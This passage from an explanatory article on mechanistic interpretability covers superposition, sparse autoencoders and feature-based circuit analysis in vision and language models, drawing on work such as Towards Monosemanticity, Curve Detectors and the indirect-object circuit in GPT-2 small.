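# How Interpretable Features Make Circuits in Neural Networks Possible to Study

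## Neurons, features and circuits in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, automatically, so nobody has written down what any of them is for. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's units, together with the connections between them, that carry out a given computation. The network's own units, its neurons, usually mix several properties of the text, so much of the recent work on language models begins by breaking the network's internal activity into features, each meant to stand for one recognisable property.

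### From tokens to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Later work on circuits relies heavily on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The first step, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token's position. Each layer multiplies the current vector by a matrix to get its input (called "reading" from the stream), computes something, and adds the result back to the stream (called "writing"). What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its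 negative. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

A transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, could at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any more sophisticated prediction requires layers, which alternate between two kinds.

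Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head performs two separate operations. The first produces the attention pattern, which determines where the head reads. The head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the current position and each earlier one, then turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The second operation uses different matrices to determine what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the copy into the current position's stream. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head might put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the information that the subject is plural, which would raise the logit of "are".

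A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, passes each number through a nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The simplest such nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices could be replaced by one, and the layer could compute only weighted sums.

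A neuron is one of these units, and its output is the single number the nonlinear function produces. The entries of the residual stream do not count as neurons, because rotating the whole stream, and the matrices that read from and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which rules out that kind of rotation and gives researchers some reason to hope that individual neurons mean something.

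### Why one neuron often has several meanings

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one kind of input and little else. Vision models, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Such neurons are rarer in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Someone who knows only that it is active can't tell which of the four the text contains, and so can't tell what information later layers are receiving from it.

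The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A single neuron then takes part in many combinations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU at the output. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each was rarely active. With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm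 if features are seldom active together.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features each lie on a separate neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features do not overlap.

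Bricken and colleagues found another way mixed neurons can arise. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must deal with four kinds of input that never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. They had hoped to train language models with clean neurons, but concluded from this result that forcing activity to be sparse would not be enough. The remaining option was to take an ordinary trained model and look for better units inside it.

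### Features as directions

The activity of a layer at one token position is a vector x with one entry per neuron, which is to say a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature, on this view, is a direction in that space, and the layer's activity is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and b is a constant offset. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along one axis. The same formula works for the residual stream, which has directions even though it has no neurons.

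If superposition is real, the list of directions (the dictionary) has to be overcomplete, meaning that it holds more directions than the space has dimensions. A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Let the directions point 120 degrees apart, as

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

and set b to zero. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle to be the best arrangement for three equally important, equally rare features. To read the features back, multiply x by each direction (a dot product) and apply a ReLU.

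| True strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Activity x | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, recovery is exact because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, the readout identifies the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no method could distinguish that input from one with no active features. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three coincide about once in a million inputs.

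The example also shows why recovery needs sparsity. Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged, so the activity (2, 0) could have come from strengths of 2, 0, 0 or 3, 1, 1 or 4, 2, 2. All three satisfy the equation, but only the first fits the assumption that few features are active at once. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs long vectors from few measurements, studies this problem in larger spaces. If at most k of d features are active at a time and their directions are suitable, a decoder that searches for sparse solutions can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k). A dictionary can therefore be many times larger than the layer it describes, provided k stays small.

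### The sparse autoencoder

In a real model, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features. They run the language model over a large body of text, record the activity vectors, and train the SAE on those.

It works in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary,

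fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned vector that detects the feature and cᵢ a learned constant. A negative constant acts as a threshold and cuts off weak interference. The decoder then adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants so as to make a loss as small as possible. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the loss averages this quantity over the recorded vectors:

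‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total strength of all active features, weighted by the constant λ. In the triangle example, strengths of 2, 0, 0 and of 3, 1, 1 rebuild (2, 0) equally well, but the penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second. Each strength is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, training could shrink the penalty toward zero by reducing every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without making the SAE any sparser.

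This loss does not measure meaning, so after training, people or other language models look at the text that activates a learned feature to judge whether it stands for anything recognisable.

The encoder is also rather crude. An exact search for the sparsest solution would have recovered the full strengths in the second row of the table, but such a search is too slow for large dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues also preferred the weaker method because a very powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE encoder is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers.

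The word "feature" covers two things here, the property that the model supposedly represents and the unit that the SAE learned. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the properties. Most papers don't make this distinction, but the two can differ. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

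In 2023, Bricken and colleagues took the method from toy data to their one-layer transformer. They trained on 8 billion activity vectors and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their dictionaries had up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token.

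Newer SAEs mostly replace the plain ReLU with a function that zeroes everything below a learned threshold (JumpReLU) or everything except the strongest few features (TopK). JumpReLU SAEs can penalise the number of active features directly, instead of their total strength. McDougall and colleagues released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter model, along with transcoders, a relative of the SAE that imitates what an MLP layer computes. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that their team had by then cut back its basic research on SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic still use SAE features to investigate and monitor for worrying behaviour, according to the June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026). For the pre-release audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used a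 different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activity vector into a description in words.

### What makes a set of units a circuit

A dictionary of features lists a model's parts, but a circuit also includes the connections between them, so it is naturally drawn as a graph. The nodes are units such as features, neurons or attention heads, and an edge represents how much activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another, or the logit of some token. Layers that are far apart can have direct edges between them because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream is still in the sum when a later layer reads it. Multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives the strength of the direct connection, which Elhage and colleagues named a virtual weight.

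Probing and steering are common techniques, but neither is enough to describe a circuit. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activity, such as whether the text is in French. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may never use it. Steering means adding or suppressing a direction in the activity and observing how the output changes. A change shows that the direction can influence the output, but doesn't show the steps in between. An account of a circuit has to explain those steps. The most demanding standard in Shi and colleagues' survey is that the account should correctly predict the results of interventions not used to build it.

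A list of the units that are active on a prompt, or that seem relevant to it, also doesn't show which of them affect the answer. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives an example, which its editors ask readers to treat as preliminary. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, it answered "Green", and two of the features active on the prompt looked nearly identical. Both responded to text about green and raised the logits of green-related tokens. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The two features differed in their edges. The first fed into later features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The second fed mainly into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second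 feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

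## Why a circuit needs parts that can be understood one at a time

The edges of the two "green" features were informative because the features at the other ends, for colour words and hex codes, also had recognisable meanings. An edge leading to a unit with four unrelated meanings would have explained very little. The case for studying circuits through features generalises this point, and it rests on five premises:

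1. A large network can be understood only if it divides into parts that make sense separately.
2. Most neurons are not such parts.
3. Sparse features mostly are.
4. Researchers can compute how features interact, and few enough interactions matter that they can list them.
5. The resulting graph describes what the network itself does.

If each neuron had one clear meaning, researchers wouldn't need features, and circuits would be easier to study. It would be much worse for the method if features mixed meanings as much as neurons do, or if the graph didn't accurately describe the network.

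### Why the parts have to make sense separately

A layer of 512 neurons, the size Bricken and colleagues studied, has 2⁵¹² possible states (about 10¹⁵⁴) even if each neuron can only be on or off, and every added neuron doubles the number. Nobody can examine them one by one. But if each neuron had a meaning that did not depend on what the others were doing, 512 descriptions would cover every state.

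Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a computer program. Like a network's activity, a program's memory has far too many states to examine, but programmers can understand it because it divides into variables. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A network's activity corresponds to the program's memory and its weights to the instructions, so understanding a weight requires knowing what the units it connects represent. Olah considers the division into variables more basic than modularity, the division of a network into blocks with separate jobs. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables is much harder.

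Real inputs fill only a tiny part of the space, but Olah argues that they still vary in too many ways, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. The exceptions include toy networks with few inputs, which are small enough to understand completely, and methods that explain a network's behaviour only near a single input. In transformers with attention layers and no MLP layers, researchers can also rewrite the whole computation in terms of inputs and outputs, which they usually understand already. To refute the premise, someone would have to give a compact and accurate account of an ordinary large model's general behaviour without dividing its activity into parts.

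### What would count for or against the other premises

Most of the evidence about neurons comes from collecting inputs that activate a neuron, weakly as well as strongly, and checking whether one description fits them all. Many neurons fail this test, including one that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These failures would matter less if the unrelated inputs caused only weak activity that later layers mostly ignored. But the failure is a matter of degree. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that neurons are easier to interpret when they are more active, and they accept that circuits traced through MLP neurons can still be useful.

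Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for features. First, researchers should be able to describe which inputs activate a feature, and the description should hold on varied data. Second, they should be able to describe the feature's effect on later layers in a way that fits the first description. Third, the features together should account for a large part of what the layer does. A dictionary of labelled features can meet the first condition and fail the other two, because a network may not use the features that people find easy to describe. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of a property in the network's activity up to an explanation of its computation. Circuit analysis needs claims near the top of that scale, which require experiments that change a feature and measure the result.

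The premise about interactions depends partly on how many there are. Ameisen and colleagues designed their method so that, on a given prompt and with attention patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones, which makes the edges computable. About a hundred features are active at each token position, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is still a lot to examine one by one. The premise would fail if the important influences were spread over so many tiny edges that pruning destroyed the explanation.

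The last premise needs its own evidence because the graph comes from an imitation of the model, in which learned features replace the MLP layers. The largest imitation that Ameisen and colleagues built of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Correcting the imitation's errors on a particular prompt makes the outputs match exactly, but the two could still reach that output by different steps. The usual check is to change a feature's activity in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

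### Rules that can be read from weights

The idea began with vision networks, where many neurons are unusually easy to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it repeats each neuron at every position in the image, and each copy gets its input from a small surrounding patch. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

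One neuron in a fairly late layer detects cars. It combines earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights favour windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such weights amount to a rule. Suppose the neuron's output is

ReLU(2 × window above + 2 × wheel below − 3),

where each input is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. A window alone gives ReLU(−1), which is 0, and so does a wheel alone. Both together give 1. In words, a window above a wheel indicates a car.

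Now suppose the wheel neuron also responds to cat faces. The weights haven't changed, but a cat sitting under a window would activate the car neuron exactly as a car does. Other neurons may cancel this mistake, or cats may rarely appear in that position in the training images, but one can't tell whether either is true from the weight of 2 alone. To interpret that weight, one would have to know all the other weights into the car neuron and which combinations of objects occur in practice. This is the same unmanageable space that studying the parts separately was supposed to avoid.

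InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it strongly. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common property. They also point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine individually.

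The most thorough work was on curves. Ten neurons in one early layer, mixed3b, each respond to curves at a particular orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one of them closely. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing how active the neuron was on each. When the neuron was strongly active, the image almost always contained a matching curve. Weak activity was harder to interpret. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activity, although some of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labelling had missed. In other tests, simple computer-drawn curves raised the neurons' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but some tiny changes in orientation or curvature had surprisingly large effects.

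Researchers can see how these neurons work from their weights. Each neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues found that when an earlier detector has the same orientation as the later neuron, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. So the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along that path. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path.

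A description like this is easy to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change, or even write the weights themselves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built a small network by hand from their account of the algorithm. Its artificial neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the natural ones. The natural circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, so their account captures the main mechanism but not all the detail. They spent months on the curve family, after expecting to need a week.

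Even in InceptionV1, some features have no clean neuron of their own. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues gave as an example of superposition. Someone following the circuit can't state a readable rule beyond that point unless they can put the car feature back together.

### What sparse autoencoders added to the curve detectors

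Even the curve neurons left gaps in the orientations they covered, two large and some smaller. Cammarata and colleagues attributed these partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations and help cover the missing angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the same network. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations for which there was no neuron.

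Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve neurons. It split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. The third might have been an artefact of the SAE, so Gorton trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened, as expected if the mixture were an artefact. Another neuron, which earlier researchers could not categorise, separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine striped patterns. These results support the premise that features are cleaner than neurons, in a network where researchers already knew a lot about what to expect. However, Gorton presented the work as a very early report and gave examples instead of a systematic measurement.

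The newest study of these detectors, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), argues that the curve neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one larger unit. The researchers used a method related to the SAE that learns blocks of several directions, so that one unit can represent a property that varies continuously. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position of the activity within the block gave the orientation. On their account, the SAE produces many separate curve features because it has to use a new direction for each range of orientations.

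A circuit still needs separable parts, and "a curve, at this angle" qualifies because a person can understand it without knowing the rest of the layer's activity. But the number of nodes in a circuit diagram seems to depend on the tool used. A diagram with one curve node and another with a node for each range of angles could describe the same computation.

### A circuit made of whole attention heads

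The main objection to the first premise is that researchers have found circuits in language models without using features. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The paper investigates how the model, given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", predicts the indirect object, "Mary", as the next word.

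They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its contribution along a chosen path with its contribution on a similar sentence with different names, and measured how far the logit of "Mary" fell relative to that of "John". This led to a circuit of 26 heads, with three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
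2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and change the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads, whose attention now falls mostly on "Mary", copy that name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, they also predicted that mentioning Mary a second time, in an extra sentence, would cause errors. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%.

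This explains the behaviour in terms of heads, but its success depends on the narrow range of sentences used. They all followed 15 templates, so a head with several functions might have performed only one of them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied the same heads on ordinary text in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. The ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. That estimate relies on human judgement, but they confirmed one case without SAEs. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance more than ablating any other head in its layer, both on copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and on completing web addresses. *Interpreting Transformers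 Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes more generally that ablating such a head shows that it is important but not what it does.

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about the position of the first "John", and that this position mattered more than the name itself, but they could not work out what the signal encoded. Kissane and colleagues decomposed the output of one of the attention layers involved into features and switched them off one at a time. Three features had a noticeable effect, and all three seemed to respond to a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after the word "and".

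They then tested this idea without SAEs. They took the outputs of two attention layers from sentences with different names and extra filler text, and inserted them at the repeated name in the original run. These sentences differed from the original in almost everything except which side of "and" the name was on, and the model kept 93% of the effect. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. Researchers had known the right heads for two years, but they got the idea for this specific answer from the features.

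The objection still has some force. Wang and colleagues' circuit shows that a part only needs to have a single meaning across the inputs that the explanation covers. For a single sentence pattern, a whole head may be good enough. The case for features is strongest when researchers want an explanation that holds across varied text, or want to know what information passes between heads. Even so, Kissane and colleagues knew where to look because they knew which heads were involved.

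The circuit was also incomplete, even for the sentences it was meant to explain. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added these to the circuit, but an automated search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task when every MLP layer after the first was removed. Studying features instead of heads would not automatically solve these problems, since a network can have backup features too.

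Researchers hope that features will give more specific answers to six questions about circuits:

| Question | What an answer in terms of features would provide |
|---|---|
| What does a unit detect and do? | One description of the inputs that activate it, and a matching one of its effects |
| Which units drive a behaviour? | Recognisable properties whose removal changes the output |
| Which unit activates which? | Connections that read as rules, such as "wheels below support car" |
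| Which steps led to an answer? | A chain of active features from the prompt to the output |
| Which connections hold generally? | Links between features that work the same way across many inputs |
| Why did attention go where it did? | The features at two positions that made a head's query and key match |

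## What a single feature detects and does

In the simplest circuit involving a feature, some text activates the feature, which then makes certain tokens more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues studied this circuit in a one-layer transformer, where only fixed matrices and a rescaling step lie between the MLP features and the output. The model's residual stream has only 128 numbers at each position, but they trained it on 100 billion tokens of text. Most of their analysis uses a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons (512).

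### How a feature changes the logits

In a deep model, a feature can act through neurons in later layers, so its effect on the output may depend on whatever else is active. A one-layer model has no later neurons. An output matrix W turns the MLP activity x into an addition to the residual stream, layer normalisation centres and rescales the stream, and the unembedding matrix U turns the result into logits. Since x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term, every feature makes its own separate contribution to the logits. For feature i, this is roughly fᵢ(x) wᵢ, where

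wᵢ = dᵢ W π L U

Here π subtracts the average of the vector's entries, and L is a fixed diagonal matrix that approximates the rescaling. The resulting vector wᵢ contains one number per vocabulary token, called the feature's logit weight for that token. The relation is only approximately linear because the real rescaling depends on the whole residual stream, including the other features. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Bricken and colleagues shifted each feature's weights to make their median zero.

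Suppose a feature has a logit weight of 0.4 for some token. When the feature's strength is 5, it adds 2 to that token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds relative to a token with weight zero by e², or about 7.4. At a strength of 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.2. Weak activity therefore has much less effect than strong activity, at least in this model.

The logit weights also provide a fairly independent check on a feature's label. SAE training uses only the MLP activity, not the matrices W and U or the model's predictions. If a label based on the input text also fits the tokens with the largest logit weights, the match can't be a result of training the SAE on both the MLP activity and the model's outputs.

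### The Arabic-script feature

One of the 4,096 features responds to text in Arabic script, which is used for Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a program can recognise the script from its character codes. For each string s, they computed log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)), which is positive if s is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training text as a whole.

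By this test, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 600 times the share. The share among active tokens rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5.

The feature also misses some Arabic text. It stays off at the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fires. The tokeniser often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature covers the first. Its activity correlates with the automatic test at 0.74 over 40 million tokens. So "Arabic script" is a good description of what activates the feature, but the model represents the script with several features.

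On the output side, most of the feature's logit weights are near zero. A small, separate group of tokens has much higher weights, mainly Arabic characters and tokens that form the first half of one. This suggests that the feature predicts more Arabic script, but the weights alone could exaggerate its role. Its effects might be too small to matter, other features might always outweigh them, or the approximation of the rescaling might be poor.

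To rule these out, Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature. They ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the activity at every position, and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens whose predictions improved were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at the highest strength they had observed. The model then generated text that fitted the feature's label.

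The Arabic feature is interesting partly because it doesn't correspond to any single neuron. Only one neuron has an example of Arabic script among the 20 inputs that activate it most strongly, and its other examples are 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction has entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value for 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported in a comment on the paper that 92% of the features were spread across more than ten neurons.

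### A twin in a second model

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights and learned a separate dictionary for it. The feature in that dictionary that best matches the Arabic feature has an activity correlation of 0.91 with it. They ran the same tests on three more features, which respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a code for writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols.

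| Feature | Correlation with the automatic test | Correlation with its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the test also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature in the dictionary. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these four features because they are easy to check. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

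Twin features match less closely in their effects on outputs. The logit weights of the two Arabic features have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features give Arabic tokens high weights, but the many small weights they give to other tokens look unrelated. In an extreme case, two features with an activity correlation of 0.98 have logit weights that correlate negatively. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes, and both predict the full stop that comes next, which is the only token with a large weight in both models.

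Bricken and colleagues suggest that the small weights are interference from superposition and would ideally be zero. If so, most of the numbers in wᵢ are noise, and only the few that stand out are useful for reading a circuit from weights. When they compared features by their weights for the tokens that actually came next in the text, features with similar activity mostly had similar effects.

### Three base64 features instead of one

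The base64 features are better evidence than the Arabic tests that researchers aren't just finding what they look for, because the Arabic tests all begin with a guess about what the feature means. A dictionary of 512 features contains one that fires throughout base64 strings, while the dictionary of 4,096 contains three. The researchers call this feature splitting, and at first they didn't know why it had happened here.

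One feature fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to further digits. This is probably because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so the character after a single-digit token can't be another digit. The model can therefore predict even a random string slightly better by treating digits separately.

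The third feature seemed to follow no rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This clue led the researchers to decode the strings that activated the feature most, and they found ordinary text in ASCII, the basic character code for English. The strongest examples for the other two features contained no ASCII text. Nobody had expected a model with 512 neurons to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, and a search for features the researchers already had in mind would not have found this one.

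### How well the typical feature does

To check whether the other features are as clear, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The sample covered the whole range of activity, because polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic if one inspects only their strongest examples. Jermyn gave up to 14 points based on confidence in an interpretation, how well the active tokens and the logit weights fitted it, and how specific it was. The ratings covered 412 activity ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score for a feature's activity range was 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it.

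The difference is big, but it depends on one rater, who was also an author. The sample also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features: 168 that never fired in 100 million examples, and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The interpretations fitted strong activity better than weak activity, which might mean some learned directions lie at a slight angle to the ones the model uses.

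Bricken and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a larger scale with Claude, which wrote a description of each feature or neuron from examples and used it to predict activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge whether a feature or neuron promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So a description of what activates a feature helps predict its effects, but the predictions are often wrong.

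When the researchers replaced the MLP activity with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose 21% as much as when they set the activity to zero. The dictionary's 4,096 features therefore recovered 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

They advise taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require more features than the last. They don't think every feature is monosemantic or easy to interpret, yet the 79% includes the contributions of features that nobody can describe. A stricter test would replace each feature's activity with the activity predicted from its written description. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for a single text of 4,096 tokens and a dictionary of 100,000 features.

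### Chains that run through the generated text

When a model writes text, each token it generates becomes part of its next input. A feature that promotes a token can therefore cause another feature to fire one step later. In the simplest case, a feature reactivates itself, as when the base64 feature promotes base64 tokens, which activate it again.

A chain of two features produces variable names such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. One fires on words in capitals and promotes the underscore, and the other fires on the underscore and promotes words in capitals. Another pair produces Tamil text in a similar way, because the tokeniser splits most Tamil characters in two. One feature fires on first halves and promotes second halves, and the other fires on second halves and promotes first halves. Bricken and colleagues also describe a system of four features for HTML, which might produce an opening tag,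 a line break, some tabs and another opening tag. In a larger dictionary, a longer chain seems to have memorised part of a legal phrase from software licences, "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE".

"Towards Monosemanticity" compares these systems of features to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. The paper says the systems aren't circuits in the usual sense, for two reasons. First, the features affect one another only through the tokens in the text, while the parts of a circuit act on one another through the network's weights. Second, the model never learned to use the features together. It was trained to predict the next token of existing text, and the features form chains only because underscores and capitalised words alternate in that text. Training on a model's own output, as in reinforcement learning, could be different, since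 features might then adapt to one another through the tokens they produce.

### Features of the model or of the text

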